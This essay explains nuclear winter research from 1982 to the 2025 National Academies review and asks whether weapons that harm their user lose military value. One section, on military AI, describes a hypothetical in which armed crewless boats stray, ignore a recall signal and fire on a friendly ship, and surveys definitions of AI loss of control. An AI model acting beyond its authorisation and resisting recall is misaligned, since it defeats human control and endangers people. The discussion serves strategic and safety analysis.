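# Nuclear winter research and the military value of weapons that can harm their user

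## What does it mean for a weapon to endanger its own user?

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling and darkness that smoke from nuclear fires would cause by blocking sunlight for weeks to years. The American scientists Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan named it in a 1983 *Science* paper, usually called TTAPS after their initials. Their calculations implied that a country launching a large nuclear attack might ruin its own harvests even if no enemy warhead reached it.

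Nuclear weapons are among several kinds of weapon that can endanger their users. Poison gas can blow back on the troops who release it, and some researchers now worry that weapons run by artificial intelligence (AI) might act beyond their orders with nobody able to call them back. It takes both historical evidence and strategic reasoning to judge whether officers and officials value a weapon less once they learn of such a danger.

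### How smoke could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that lights fires kilometres away, and the blast wave starts more fires by wrecking buildings. With enough fuel and the right weather, these can merge into a firestorm, a mass fire whose rising column of hot air carries soot upward. According to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress ordered, rain and settling clear particles from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but air in the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, mixes so little vertically that soot can stay there for years. The soot absorbs sunlight before it can warm the ground. Land cools fast, the oceans cool more slowly, and crops fail. Winds spread the smoke far beyond the countries at war and over the attacker's own fields, so the fires lit by the attacker's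 warheads can harm the attacker even if nobody fires back.

*A National Pragmatic Safety Limit for Nuclear Weapons* (2018) uses the word "blow-back" for the harm a weapon does to its own user, and derives the rule that no country should own more nuclear weapons than it would take to do unacceptable environmental harm to itself. *Thoughts on Nuclear Winter*, an essay in the magazine Resources, groups people by what they believed beforehand. It addresses the news that a first strike could harm the attacker to those who thought a nuclear war winnable, if any such people exist.

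Scientists are unsure how severe the cooling would be. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2023), in *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk*, single out two quantities that scientists still dispute: how much material would burn, and how much of the sooty smoke would reach the stratosphere. Depending on these quantities, the result could be a severe winter, a moderate one, or cooling that hardly anyone would notice. The danger to the attacker also depends on what it chooses to hit, because a warhead that bursts over a city would burn far more material than one that bursts over a missile silo in empty country.

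### The vocabulary of nuclear strategy

Strategists' terms for nuclear war assume an enemy who can strike back. A *first strike* is an attack meant to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces before the opponent can use them. For example, Soviet missiles would hit American silos and bomber bases. *Retaliation* is the attacked country's response. In this example, American submarines that survived because they were at sea would fire at targets in the Soviet Union.

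*Deterrence* means preventing an attack by threatening a reply that the attacker would find unacceptable. For example, Soviet leaders hold back their missiles because enemy submarines could strike back. Scouras and his co-authors say the threat requires both the capability to inflict the damage and the will to do so, as judged by the adversary. The University of Illinois' *Some Nuclear War Terms and Definitions* defines mutual assured destruction as a situation in which each side can still destroy the other after absorbing a first strike.

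*Extended deterrence* is a promise to use nuclear weapons in defence of an ally. During the Cold War, the United States told its NATO allies in Europe that it might answer a Soviet tank invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons, even if the United States itself had not been attacked. NATO governments relied on that promise because they thought Soviet conventional forces were overwhelming. It was harder to believe than a promise to retaliate for an attack on the United States, because it would be harder for a president to carry out.

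*Self-deterrence* is restraint that comes from expecting one's own weapon to harm oneself, whatever the enemy does. A US president who holds back because the smoke would kill the wheat in Kansas is deterring himself, and would do so even if the Soviet Union had no missiles. Some strategists use the word more loosely, for any restraint that comes from fear of the enemy's reply. That fear was common long before the nuclear winter research of 1983. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) reproduces a top-secret 1952 study from RAND, then the US Air Force's civilian research arm, which concluded that large-scale "reciprocal" use of nuclear weapons against cities "would not fall short of national suicide for both sides". The RAND analysts expected each side to destroy the other, whereas the nuclear winter scientists said an attacker might destroy itself even if the enemy never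 fired back.

### The situation in 1983

By 1983 the United States and the Soviet Union together had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union had deployed a new intermediate-range missile, the SS-20, and NATO was responding with intermediate-range missiles of its own in Europe. Extended deterrence was therefore a current political issue when TTAPS appeared that year.

American war plans took little account of fire, let alone smoke. In *Whole World on Fire*, a history of how the US government predicted nuclear damage, Eden found that planners counted blast damage and ignored firestorms, although American bombs had burned both Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In one of her examples, summarised by Burr, a 300-kiloton weapon (about 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb) explodes above the Pentagon and sets fire to 40 to 65 square miles within tens of minutes, far more than the blast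 would wreck.

In the 1950s, officials briefed one another on fallout, the radioactive dust that comes down after an explosion. Yet in 1960, after visiting the planners, President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, complained that they measured damage only by blast and neglected heat, fire and fallout. The planning staff was not persuaded. Its analysts wrote in June 1961 that firestorms "may or may not occur", and for that reason considered them useless for planning.

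Two physicists, Harold Brode and Richard Small, reopened the question of fire damage in June 1983 in a study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon body that sponsored research on weapons effects. They argued that planners could predict fire damage about as reliably as blast damage, and they wanted it counted because fire would destroy a target more completely. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, who cancelled this line of research in the early 1990s, thought the effort unnecessary, saying "fire is gravy". Neither view treated extra fire as a harm to the side that lit it. The nuclear winter calculations implied that it was one, because each additional burning city would add to the smoke over the attacker's own country. The plans had left out climate because, as Scouras and colleagues report, the government scientists responsible for understanding weapons effects were unaware of nuclear winter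 until TTAPS came out.

### Three ways a weapon can hurt its owner

Nuclear winter would harm the user through the combined effect of a great many fires, even if every warhead worked as designed. A few warheads would probably not disturb the climate much.

Gas can hurt its user by drifting back. Chlorine released from a cylinder moves with the wind, so it may injure either the enemy or the soldiers who released it. The danger depends less on the quantity of gas than on when and where it is released, and a commander can reduce it by waiting for a better wind, issuing masks, or putting the gas in shells that burst far away.

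An AI weapon could hurt its user by *escaping control*. Suppose a navy sends armed, crewless boats to patrol one strait, but the software steers them into another, keeps them going after the recall signal and fires on a friendly ship. A single system may be enough to do this, in any weather. The weapon may still be very good at finding and hitting targets, which would make the accident worse.

Writers on AI disagree about how much has to go wrong before the phrase "loss of control" applies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise requires that there be "no clear path" back. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) sets a lower bar, applying the phrase when a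 model diverges from its authorised constraints and a human operator can no longer prevent or limit the undesired result. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, found no common definition and proposed three degrees. "Deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and of the utmost severity, and their example is human extinction. They also found that American defence documents use the phrase for different events, such as an adversary gaining control of a weapon.

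Commanders are better served by a low threshold for loss of control, under which it occurs when an AI system acts outside what its operators authorised and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. A drone that mistakes a tractor for a tank has made an ordinary error if its operator calls it off at once. The crewless boats in the wrong strait are out of control even if the navy recovers them by evening, because an armed system can do a lot of damage in a few hours.

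This definition covers events much milder than the catastrophes considered in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and evidence of these milder events does not establish that the catastrophes could occur. In August 2026, the Singapore document still described researchers' findings as evidence about component capabilities, not as proof that current systems can cause full loss of control.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for its more severe scenarios: a system capable of undermining human control, a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Of these, armed forces have the most direct influence over the setting, because they decide which networks a system can reach and what it may do without permission. This is one reason such a danger need not lead them to give the system up.

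### Private harm and shared harm

It also matters who else gets hurt. *Private harm* falls only on the side that uses the weapon, while *shared harm* falls on all sides, whoever used it. Gas that blows back into the trench it came from is almost entirely private harm, and the enemy may even benefit. Nuclear winter is shared harm. The National Academies note that, in 1980s projections, virtually every country would suffer whether or not it had joined the war, and in the worst scenarios many of the dead would be from countries that had taken no part.

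AI could cause private harm, such as when a drone attacks its own battalion, or shared harm, such as when a cyber weapon spreads through the civilian networks both sides depend on. A single incident could easily begin as private harm and become shared.

An army that suffers private harm has a strong reason to fix the problem, because it is weaker against its rival until it does, and it can fix the problem alone. Shared harm gives a country less reason to act, because a country that renounces the weapon is still exposed to the harm from everyone else's. Scouras and his co-authors make this point about nuclear winter. Any of the major nuclear powers might cause one by itself, so none of them can rule it out alone.

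### Perceived military value and how it can change

Scharre and Lamberth (2022) attribute the success or failure of attempts to ban or limit weapons partly to whether governments want the limit. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), this depends on how a country weighs a weapon's perceived military value against its "perceived horribleness", such as inhumane effects on combatants. Harm to the user is better counted as a reduction in military value, because horribleness is mostly about what the weapon does to other people.

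*Perceived military value* is what officials and officers believe a weapon adds to their power to fight, deter or coerce, net of its drawbacks. A weapon that would ruin its owner in a war may still frighten an enemy in peacetime, so it could lose most of its value for fighting but almost none of its value for deterrence. The definition concerns beliefs because the science affects deterrence and crises only as far as it changes what people believe. If nuclear winter is real, though, it will damage a country that fights a large nuclear war whatever its generals think.

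Historians can observe what armed forces do with a weapon after they learn that it may harm them, although beliefs themselves cannot be observed directly. There are four outcomes to look for.

| Outcome | What it could mean for nuclear weapons | What it could mean for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon is redesigned | Warheads with lower yields, or ones that explode underground and start fewer fires | A shutdown circuit that the system's own software cannot reach |
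| Its use is restricted | Orders not to strike cities or other places full of fuel | A person must approve every target |
| Its role shrinks | A smaller arsenal, kept to deter nuclear attack and no longer to stop an invasion | Software that used to pick targets now only schedules repairs |
| It is given up | The country dismantles its warheads | The armed forces withdraw the system and do not replace it |

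The ways armed forces respond to a weapon that endangers its user are not equally good evidence that the weapon has lost military value. A redesign can make it more valuable than before, for example by making a gas shell safer for the gunners. A restriction may reduce its value only slightly if hardly anyone wanted the forbidden use. A smaller role is better evidence of lost value, and giving the weapon up is the best evidence, provided that the armed forces did so because of the harm and not because something superior had become available.

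That proviso creates a problem in the nuclear case. Yields and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War, which is roughly what someone worried about nuclear winter would have wanted. But Scouras and his co-authors attribute the reductions to more accurate weapons, arms control and the end of the Cold War. As far as they can tell, no nuclear state has changed its warfighting plans because of nuclear winter.

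## What did the nuclear winter studies calculate, and have the results held up?

To work out whether a large nuclear attack would ruin the attacker's own harvests, a researcher has to estimate how many warheads explode and over what, how much fuel burns, how much of it becomes smoke, how high the smoke rises, how much of it the rain removes, how much sunlight the rest blocks, how far the temperature falls, and what the cold does to crops. Many of these quantities are multiplied together, so if four of them are each too high by a factor of two, the calculated smoke will be sixteen times too thick, unless other errors cancel them out.

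### Crutzen and Birks

In 1981 the Swedish journal Ambio planned a special issue on nuclear war and asked the Dutch atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about the ozone layer. The contributors worked from one hypothetical war, set in June 1985, with 14,741 warheads and 5,742 megatons (a megaton is the explosive energy of a million tons of TNT). Crutzen and an American colleague, John Birks, went on to study the pollution that fires would release, which led them to consider smoke. The US defence secretary later recounted this history in a report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger 1985). According to the report, the two chemists reasoned from records of forest fires and assumed that a million square kilometres of forest might burn, an area about the size of Egypt.

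Crutzen and Birks (1982), in *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War*, concluded that smoke would cut midday sunlight at the ground by at least a factor of two, as on an overcast day, and possibly by more than a factor of a hundred, leaving near-darkness. They did not calculate how cold it would get. Later estimates of how much forest would burn were far smaller, but a September 1985 review in Physics Today noted that Crutzen and Birks had also identified cities and petroleum stores as a possibly larger source of smoke. Crutzen soon turned his attention to those sources. Crutzen, Galbally and Bruhl (1984), in *Atmospheric Effects From Post-Nuclear Fires*, added up the fuels that might burn and estimated that they would produce more than 100 teragrams (Tg, or millions of metric tons) of black smoke.

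### The TTAPS calculation

The five TTAPS scientists had studied asteroid impacts, volcanic eruptions and dust storms on Mars, all of which put fine particles between the Sun and a planet's surface. They were already calculating the effect of dust from nuclear explosions, and they added the smoke when they heard about it. Their paper, *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), drew on some 50 cases.

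In the base case, 10,400 weapons explode with a total yield of 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it over cities and industry. DeHaas, in a review of the smoke's chemistry, reports that this produces 225 Tg of smoke, 5 percent of which persists into the stratosphere. Explosions at ground level also suck up soil. The CIA's *The Soviet Approach to Nuclear Winter* (1984), a secret assessment that begins by summarising the American science, puts the resulting dust at about 960 Tg, four-fifths of it in the stratosphere. Ton for ton, dust affects the climate much less than soot because it mostly scatters light, whereas soot absorbs it. About 10 Tg of pure soot can disturb the climate as much as 100 Tg of particles that only scatter light.

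The 1983 TTAPS study used averages rather than a list of real targets. In *Climate and Smoke* (1990), Turco, Toon and colleagues recalled assuming that about 4 percent of the mass of burning urban fuel would turn into smoke, and that rain set off by the fires would immediately wash out a quarter to a half of that smoke. A hundred tons of timber, tar and furniture would therefore leave 2 or 3 tons of smoke in the air after the rain.

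The next step turns a mass of smoke into lost sunlight. The optical depth of a smoke layer is

τ = kM / A

where M is the mass of smoke, A is the area over which it spreads, and k is the area of light that each gram intercepts. Direct sunlight falling straight down through the layer shrinks to a fraction e^(−τ) of its normal strength. The Northern Hemisphere has an area of about 2.55 × 10^14 square metres, and 225 Tg is 2.25 × 10^14 grams, so if the smoke spreads evenly there is about 0.9 grams above each square metre, roughly the weight of a paper clip. At about 5 square metres per gram the optical depth is 4.4, and only about 1 percent of the direct sunlight gets through.

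The ground would be slightly brighter than that. A coefficient of 5 counts all the light that smoke removes from the direct beam, including scattered light, some of which still reaches the ground from other parts of the sky. The authors later reported that their smoke had an absorption coefficient of only 1.5 to 2 square metres per gram. That gives an optical depth for absorption alone of between 1.3 and 1.8, and they put it at roughly 1.4. Accordingly, average light levels in the 1983 abstract fall to "a few percent" of normal.

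The smoke absorbs sunlight while the ground beneath keeps radiating heat as infrared. Soot absorbs infrared only about a tenth as well as it absorbs visible light, so the heat escapes much more easily than the sunlight gets in. TTAPS reported land temperatures of −15°C to −25°C in many of the wars it simulated. In the base case, the land stayed below freezing for about three months, according to the CIA summary.

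TTAPS left the last link, crop loss, to others. Biologists readily saw what its temperature estimates meant for farming. A sudden frost in the growing season can kill a crop outright, and much smaller temperature changes can harm tropical plants, so researchers considered the season of the attack early on. TTAPS predicted that smoke and dust would encircle the Earth within one to two weeks, which would give farmers far from the targets little warning.

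The most surprising case was a small attack, in which 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each exploded over about 100 cities. The total yield was 100 megatons, a fiftieth of that in the base case, yet TTAPS calculated an optical depth greater than 2 for weeks and freezing temperatures on land for months, even in summer. With the coefficient used above, an optical depth of 2 takes only about 100 Tg of smoke, a little under half the amount in the base case. The amount of smoke decreased much less than the yield because every warhead now exploded where fuel was densest. This case suggested a very low climatic threshold, the supposed scale of attack above which severe cooling would follow, and Sagan (1983) based his argument for very deep cuts in arsenals on such findings.

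### A planet without oceans

TTAPS used a one-dimensional model, which represents how the atmosphere varies with height but not from place to place. It ran the model separately for an all-land surface and an all-ocean surface, so the model could not represent winds carrying heat from sea to land. Oceans cover almost three-quarters of the planet and store an enormous amount of heat, so leaving out their influence on the land exaggerates the cold, especially near coasts. TTAPS acknowledged this.

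Weinberger's report listed other limitations of the model. Because the model had no geography, the smoke began as an even layer over the whole hemisphere, whereas in a real war it would start as thousands of separate plumes and take weeks to spread. This made the temperature fall too fast. The model also removed smoke at the atmosphere's normal rate, though a sky full of hot smoke would have different winds and rain. Nobody knew whether those changes would clear the smoke faster or more slowly. The defence secretary had an interest in the answer because it could affect his department's war plans, but the report's criticisms were fair, and it still called the model a valuable research tool.

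### Corrections in the 1980s

TTAPS set off what Johns Hopkins APL's *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024) calls a "fierce debate" that lasted for the rest of the decade. A study at the Livermore weapons laboratory had already reached qualitatively similar results in August 1983. Soviet modellers soon reported severe cooling too, but the CIA assessment found that they had taken nearly all their ideas and data from American work, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked.

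The National Research Council, part of the National Academies, published the first full review in December 1984, funded by the Defense Nuclear Agency. Its committee estimated that a baseline war of 6,500 megatons would produce 180 Tg of smoke, with a plausible range from 20 to 650 Tg. The central figure is close to the one in TTAPS, but the range includes outcomes from a modest disturbance to one worse than the TTAPS base case. The committee concluded only that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects across the northern temperate zone.

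Richard Small and Brian Bush of Pacific-Sierra Research then estimated the smoke from wildland fires target by target, which TTAPS had not tried to do for any kind of target. They gave each of 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities its own monthly weather, vegetation and chance of fire spreading. Their smoke estimate was lower than the comparable part of the TTAPS estimate by a factor of more than 30 in July and almost 300 in January, when fields are wet or under snow. Turco (1986), in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, reported a later analysis that raised their estimate about tenfold, still well below the TTAPS figure.

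The factor of 300 is not fatal to the theory, because wildfires were never the main source of smoke. Burning cities supplied about 1.1 of the absorption optical depth of 1.4 in the earlier work, so the total would drop by only about a fifth even if no forest or field burned. Small and Bush did weaken the case for a nuclear winter after an attack confined to missile silos in open country, which is also the attack a military planner might most want to make.

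The climate calculations changed more. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, used a three-dimensional model with real continents, seasons and oceans. In a 1986 *Foreign Affairs* article, *Nuclear Winter Reappraised*, they reported summer temperatures closer to autumn than to deep winter, and judged that the most apocalyptic conclusions now had a "vanishingly low level of probability". In their model, sea air reached the land and rain removed some of the smoke as it spread.

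Thompson and Schneider had also started the smoke at a low altitude. Half of it lay below 2.8 kilometres, the lowest midpoint among the smoke profiles that researchers were using; the highest was 6.5 kilometres. Sunlight heats smoke and lifts it, and smoke that starts higher is more likely to rise above the rain. In simulations of July wars, 25 to 40 percent of the smoke escaped removal by rain when it started from the low profile, and up to 60 percent did when it started higher. Thompson and Schneider were right that the temperatures calculated in 1983 were too cold, but their figures depended on a smoke height that nobody had measured over a burning modern city.

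The largest international effort came from the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), a body of the world's scientific unions. Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues (1986) covered the physics in *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume I*. Three of the six authors, Crutzen, Ackerman and Turco, had already published on nuclear winter, so the volume was not an independent check. A second SCOPE volume dealt with agriculture and ecology and found that hunger might kill more people than the explosions. By 1988, after five years of work, SCOPE was recommending that modellers use hemispheric smoke optical depths anywhere from 0.3 to 3, a tenfold range, and it attached no probabilities to them.

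### The authors' own revision

In January 1990 the five TTAPS scientists published new estimates in *Science*. They now began with a stock-take of what there was to burn in the NATO and Warsaw Pact countries, about 10,000 Tg in all, and assumed that roughly half would go up in flames. They also counted only soot, not smoke in general. Their central values were these:

| Fuel | Burned (Tg) | Share that becomes soot | Soot (Tg) |
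|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and lumber | 4,000 | 1% | 40 |
| Petroleum in main depots and refineries | 400 | 6% | 24 |
| Petroleum in smaller stores | 200 | 6% | 12 |
| Plastics | 200 | 8% | 16 |
| Asphalt roofing | 125 | 10% | 12.5 |
| Vegetation | 150 | 0.3% | 0.45 |
| Total | 5,075 | about 2% | 105 |

Oil, plastics and asphalt make up less than a fifth of the fuel in this table but about three-fifths of the soot. The danger therefore depends heavily on a fairly small number of places, since about 200 sites held two-thirds of the world's refining capacity. Turco and colleagues thought that attacks on refineries alone, with only a few megatons, could produce an average optical depth of about 1. Refineries are classic military targets, and attacking them could produce a great deal of soot even if a commander spared every residential district.

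The optical depth is calculated with the same formula as before. Each gram of soot absorbs the light falling on about 7 square metres. If rain removes 20 percent of the 105 Tg at once, the remaining 84 Tg spread over the hemisphere gives an absorption optical depth of 2.3, higher than the 1.4 of the earlier work. But the authors gave a range for every entry, and the result was 0.24 with all the low values and 10.4 with all the high ones. Even at 0.24, they expected average sunlight to fall by about a third.

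The conclusion stayed fairly stable between the two papers, but the estimates behind it changed considerably. Estimates of some fuels, such as construction lumber, fell to between a half and a third of the early figures, while the estimate of soot per ton of fuel rose five- or sixfold. The authors now expected fire-driven rain to remove only 10 to 25 percent of the soot, because fresh soot repels water. In one set of experiments, only about 1 percent of soot particles from kerosene could seed a cloud droplet, compared with 25 to 75 percent of particles from wood smoke. The authors described these revisions as "mutually compensating" and said the predicted effects had changed by no more than a factor of two.

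The original estimate put land temperatures at −15°C to −25°C, some 30 to 40 degrees below the usual yearly average of about 13°C. The 1990 paper gives average summer cooling of 10 to 20 degrees in the northern mid-latitudes. In comparing the old model with newer ones, it halved the old model's temperature drops to allow for the oceans. The headline cooling therefore fell by about half, and would have fallen further if the estimate of soot had not gone up.

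The later three-dimensional simulations also show how cooling varies with smoke. For a war in July, land between 30 and 70 degrees north cooled by an average of about 5°C at an optical depth of 0.3, 13°C at 1, and 22°C at 3, with drops of 30°C or more deep inside the continents. These figures show no threshold at which the climate suddenly becomes unbearable, although three points are not many. Average July rainfall over the same land fell by about 75 percent across the whole range of optical depths, and the Asian summer monsoon failed in most of the models. Drought could therefore destroy a harvest even with too little smoke to cause a dramatic freeze.

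In simulations of a winter war, the immediate cooling was only a few degrees because there was less sunlight to block. An attacker counting on this would have had to wait for the right month, as a gas officer waits for the right wind. Even in 1990 this would have been a bad plan, because the simulations already showed some of the smoke staying in the atmosphere for about a year and shading the next growing season.

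### What nature and Kuwait can test

In the review *Nuclear winter*, Rutgers University climate scientist Robock (2010) concedes that the theory "cannot be tested in the real world" and turns to natural events that resemble parts of it, such as volcanic eruptions, forest fires, Martian dust storms, and the cooling that occurs at night and in winter.

Temperature records from forest fires in 1987 leave little doubt that thick smoke cools the land below it. In September, wildfire smoke lay over the Klamath River valley, near the border of Oregon and California, for three weeks, and daytime temperatures there fell as much as 20°C below normal. Earlier that year, smoke from huge fires in China lowered daytime temperatures in Alaska by 2 to 6°C. Night temperatures hardly changed in either case. These records do not show how much soot from a burning city would reach the stratosphere.

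The Kuwait oil fires came closer to a test of that. In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, which burned for months. Sagan had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to damage harvests in South Asia. Under the plume it was dark at noon and several degrees colder, but most of the smoke stayed in the lowest few kilometres of the atmosphere, and the harvest damage he had warned of did not occur. Sagan later acknowledged that he had been wrong.

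He was wrong about how high the smoke would rise, which was also where Thompson and Schneider had differed from TTAPS. The fires showed that sunlight does not always lift black smoke to great altitudes, and this counts against confident predictions. They are less useful as evidence about cities, because each well was a separate jet of flame in the desert, whereas a firestorm draws the heat of many square kilometres into a single column. The wells also burned crude oil, and the 1990 paper had already noted some evidence that soot from crude oil seeds cloud droplets more readily than soot from refined fuel.

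### Simulations with modern climate models

Research on nuclear winter slowed after the Kuwait oil fires and revived in 2007, when Robock, Toon and others began putting soot into the models that climatologists use to study global warming. The standard amounts are now 5 Tg of soot for a war between India and Pakistan with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs on cities, and 150 Tg for a war between the United States and Russia. Spread evenly over the globe, these amounts would have optical depths of about 0.07 and 2.1, using the 1990 coefficient of 7 square metres per gram. The smaller amount would block about 7 percent of direct sunlight and the larger nearly 90 percent.

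The biggest change from the 1980s is how long the soot lasts. Today's models extend much higher, and in them the sun-warmed soot keeps rising until it is far above any weather. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the soot as persisting for more than a decade, compared with about a year in the 1990 estimate. If that is right, no choice of season would help an attacker. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (Redfern, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020) summarises work by Toon and colleagues in which even the 5 Tg war, with a total yield of only 1.5 megatons, cools the world by an average of 1.25°C for several years.

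The soot also heats the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone. In the simulations that Xu and colleagues use, the world loses 25 to 40 percent of its ozone after a 5 Tg war and, at worst, about 75 percent after a 150 Tg war. They calculate that the smaller war would cause 5,300 to 9,800 extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia in the first 10 to 15 years. After the larger war there would be about 8,500 fewer such deaths than without a war, because so much soot would stay overhead that it would shade people from ultraviolet light. Xu and colleagues assume that the population of the year 2000 survives and goes on living as before, which would not happen after a 150 Tg war.

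Hunger is by far the larger danger. Xia, Robock and colleagues fed the simulated weather into models of crops, fisheries and livestock, and published the results in *Nature Food* in 2022. They estimated that about 255 million people would be without food at the end of the second year after a war that produced 5 Tg of soot, and more than 5 billion after one that produced 150 Tg. A war between India and Pakistan could leave more than 2 billion without food if they used a few hundred larger weapons, enough to produce 37 to 47 Tg of soot.

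These totals depend as much on assumptions about people as on assumptions about weather. The researchers assumed that international food trade would stop and that each country would distribute its food to keep as many people as possible alive on full rations. Many people would be saved if trade continued or farmers quickly switched to hardier crops. Looting, fuel shortages and the collapse of fertiliser supplies would add to the deaths, but the crop models leave out most of these effects. The totals are best read as the number of people the remaining food could not support under the researchers' assumptions. For a government considering whether to use its own weapons, the distribution of deaths among countries matters more than the total. Attacking gives a country no protection from the cooling, and the United States and Russia grow their grain at the northern latitudes where it is worst.

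### The dispute over how much soot rises

Most of these simulations begin with the soot already in the atmosphere. The modeller chooses an amount and a height, such as 5 Tg near the top of the lower atmosphere, and the model calculates how the climate responds. Several climate models now agree fairly well on that response, but their agreement is not evidence that the chosen amount and height are realistic.

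Jon Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tried to calculate the first part. They simulated a single explosion and its fire in fine detail, found that most of the smoke stayed low, and fed the resulting smoke profile into a global climate model. They concluded that a war between India and Pakistan would probably not disturb the climate much.

Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen replied that the team had simulated a fire in the wrong place. The simulated bomb went off over a suburban district of Atlanta that includes a golf course. Redfern and colleagues report that the target area held about 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and the simulated area as a whole about 9. The bombing of Germany and Japan in the Second World War suggests that firestorms need more than 40. The Los Alamos simulation also had a dry, stable atmosphere and a fairly brisk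 wind, which all tend to limit how high smoke rises.

Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two sides are. For 100 bombs to produce 5 Tg of soot, each must produce 50,000 tons. A Hiroshima-sized bomb might set fire to a circle about 2 kilometres in radius, or 12.6 square kilometres, so each square metre would have to yield about 4 kilograms of soot. At the average soot share in the 1990 table, about 2 percent, that requires some 200 kilograms of fuel per square metre, more than 20 times the average in the Los Alamos simulation. A dense city centre may hold that much fuel, but a golf course certainly does not. The amount of fuel affects both how much soot the fire makes and how much heat there is to lift it.

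Studies disagree about whether heavier fuel would send soot into the stratosphere. The Los Alamos team responded with further simulations in which fires with heavier fuel ran short of oxygen, burned slowly and still left most of their soot low in the atmosphere. But when Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Livermore (2020) varied the fuel in one set of models, heavy fuel sent soot into the stratosphere and years of cooling followed. With light fuel, the soot stayed low and rain soon removed it.

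Redfern and colleagues, including Toon, one of the original TTAPS authors, studied the effect of weather instead. They simulated fires 2 and 4 kilometres in radius and varied the wind, the humidity and the stability of the air. Humidity made the most difference. When moist air rises in a fire column, its vapour condenses into cloud and releases heat that pushes the column higher. Stronger winds kept the smoke lower. The humidity result suggests that the dry air in the Los Alamos simulation kept its smoke too low. However, Redfern's simulation left out the removal of smoke by rain, which moist air also produces. It also left out the heating of smoke by sunlight, which would have lifted it higher. The fuel was logging debris at 13 kilograms per square metre, the densest available in the program.

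On present evidence, the amount of soot that a nuclear war between countries like India and Pakistan would put into the stratosphere is uncertain by at least a factor of ten, and the low end of that range would cause little or no cooling. The Los Alamos result is harder to extend to a war between the United States and Russia, which would involve thousands of explosions, many of them near refineries, ports and dense city centres. The climate would escape harm only if smoke very consistently failed to rise, but it is still unclear how much harm such a war would do.

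### The official reviews

The National Academies' 2025 review examined each stage from the weapons used to the effects on society and found large gaps in knowledge at every one, especially about what there is to burn in modern cities and how such fires behave. The committee did not offer a new best estimate. It recommended that American agencies organise a comparison in which different groups run their fire and climate models on the same agreed cases, since the Los Alamos and Rutgers groups have mostly argued over different ones.

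The United Nations has also returned to the subject, for the first time since its 1988 study of the climatic effects of nuclear war. Ireland and New Zealand proposed an independent scientific panel, and the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved it in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom, all nuclear-armed, voted against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December. The panel is to examine the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war at local to global scales, from the first days to the decades afterwards. The Secretary-General appointed its 21 members in July 2025, and their report is due in 2027.

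## If using a weapon ruins its user, what follows for strategy?

Sagan worked out what the TTAPS results would mean for strategy in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, winter 1983/84). He argued that a country launching a large first strike would be committing suicide even if its victim never fired back, and that the world's strategic arsenals should therefore shrink by more than 90 percent.

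### From a threshold to disarmament

Sagan started from a climatic threshold, which he put "very roughly" at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The range is wide partly because the choice of targets matters so much. He estimated that a few hundred explosions over cities would make about 100 Tg of smoke, enough to cross the threshold. An attack on missile silos would need 2,000 to 3,000 large ground-level explosions to cross it, through dust and the fires around the silos.

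He then estimated how many warheads a first strike would require. The United States had about 1,050 land-based strategic missiles and the Soviet Union about 1,400, and each had several dozen bomber bases, along with command posts and submarine ports. An attacker would want two or three warheads on each target to be confident of destroying it, so a convincing first strike would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, which is close to the threshold or well beyond it. The wind might carry the smoke to the attacker's own country ten days after a successful strike.

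Leaders who understood that using these weapons would ruin their own country would be less likely to strike first, but Sagan still argued for dismantling most of them because wars can start without a rational decision. He thought people could be sure that no computer fault, unauthorised launch or "madness in high office" would cause a nuclear winter only if arsenals were below the threshold for one. The two superpowers had about 18,000 strategic warheads, so a 90 percent cut would leave 1,800, still within his range for the threshold, and reaching 500 would take a cut of about 97 percent. He thought deterrence would survive such cuts, because in the 1950s and 1960s governments had publicly described arsenals of around a thousand warheads as sufficient. He did not think missile defences could replace the cuts, because even optimists expected at least 5 to 30 percent of attacking missiles to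 get through, and 5 percent of 18,000 warheads is 900.

Since the later simulations showed no sharp threshold, any threshold is better understood as the amount of harm a government refuses to accept than as a property of the atmosphere. Small and Bush's low estimates for fires around silos also weakened the claim that a first strike would ruin the attacker even if the other side never retaliated. Sagan had pointed out that many other strategic targets, especially in Europe and Asia, are close enough to cities or forests to start large fires. That is plausible, but the harm to the attacker would then depend on what burns around airfields, ports and headquarters, and an attacker who knew this could avoid the most flammable targets.

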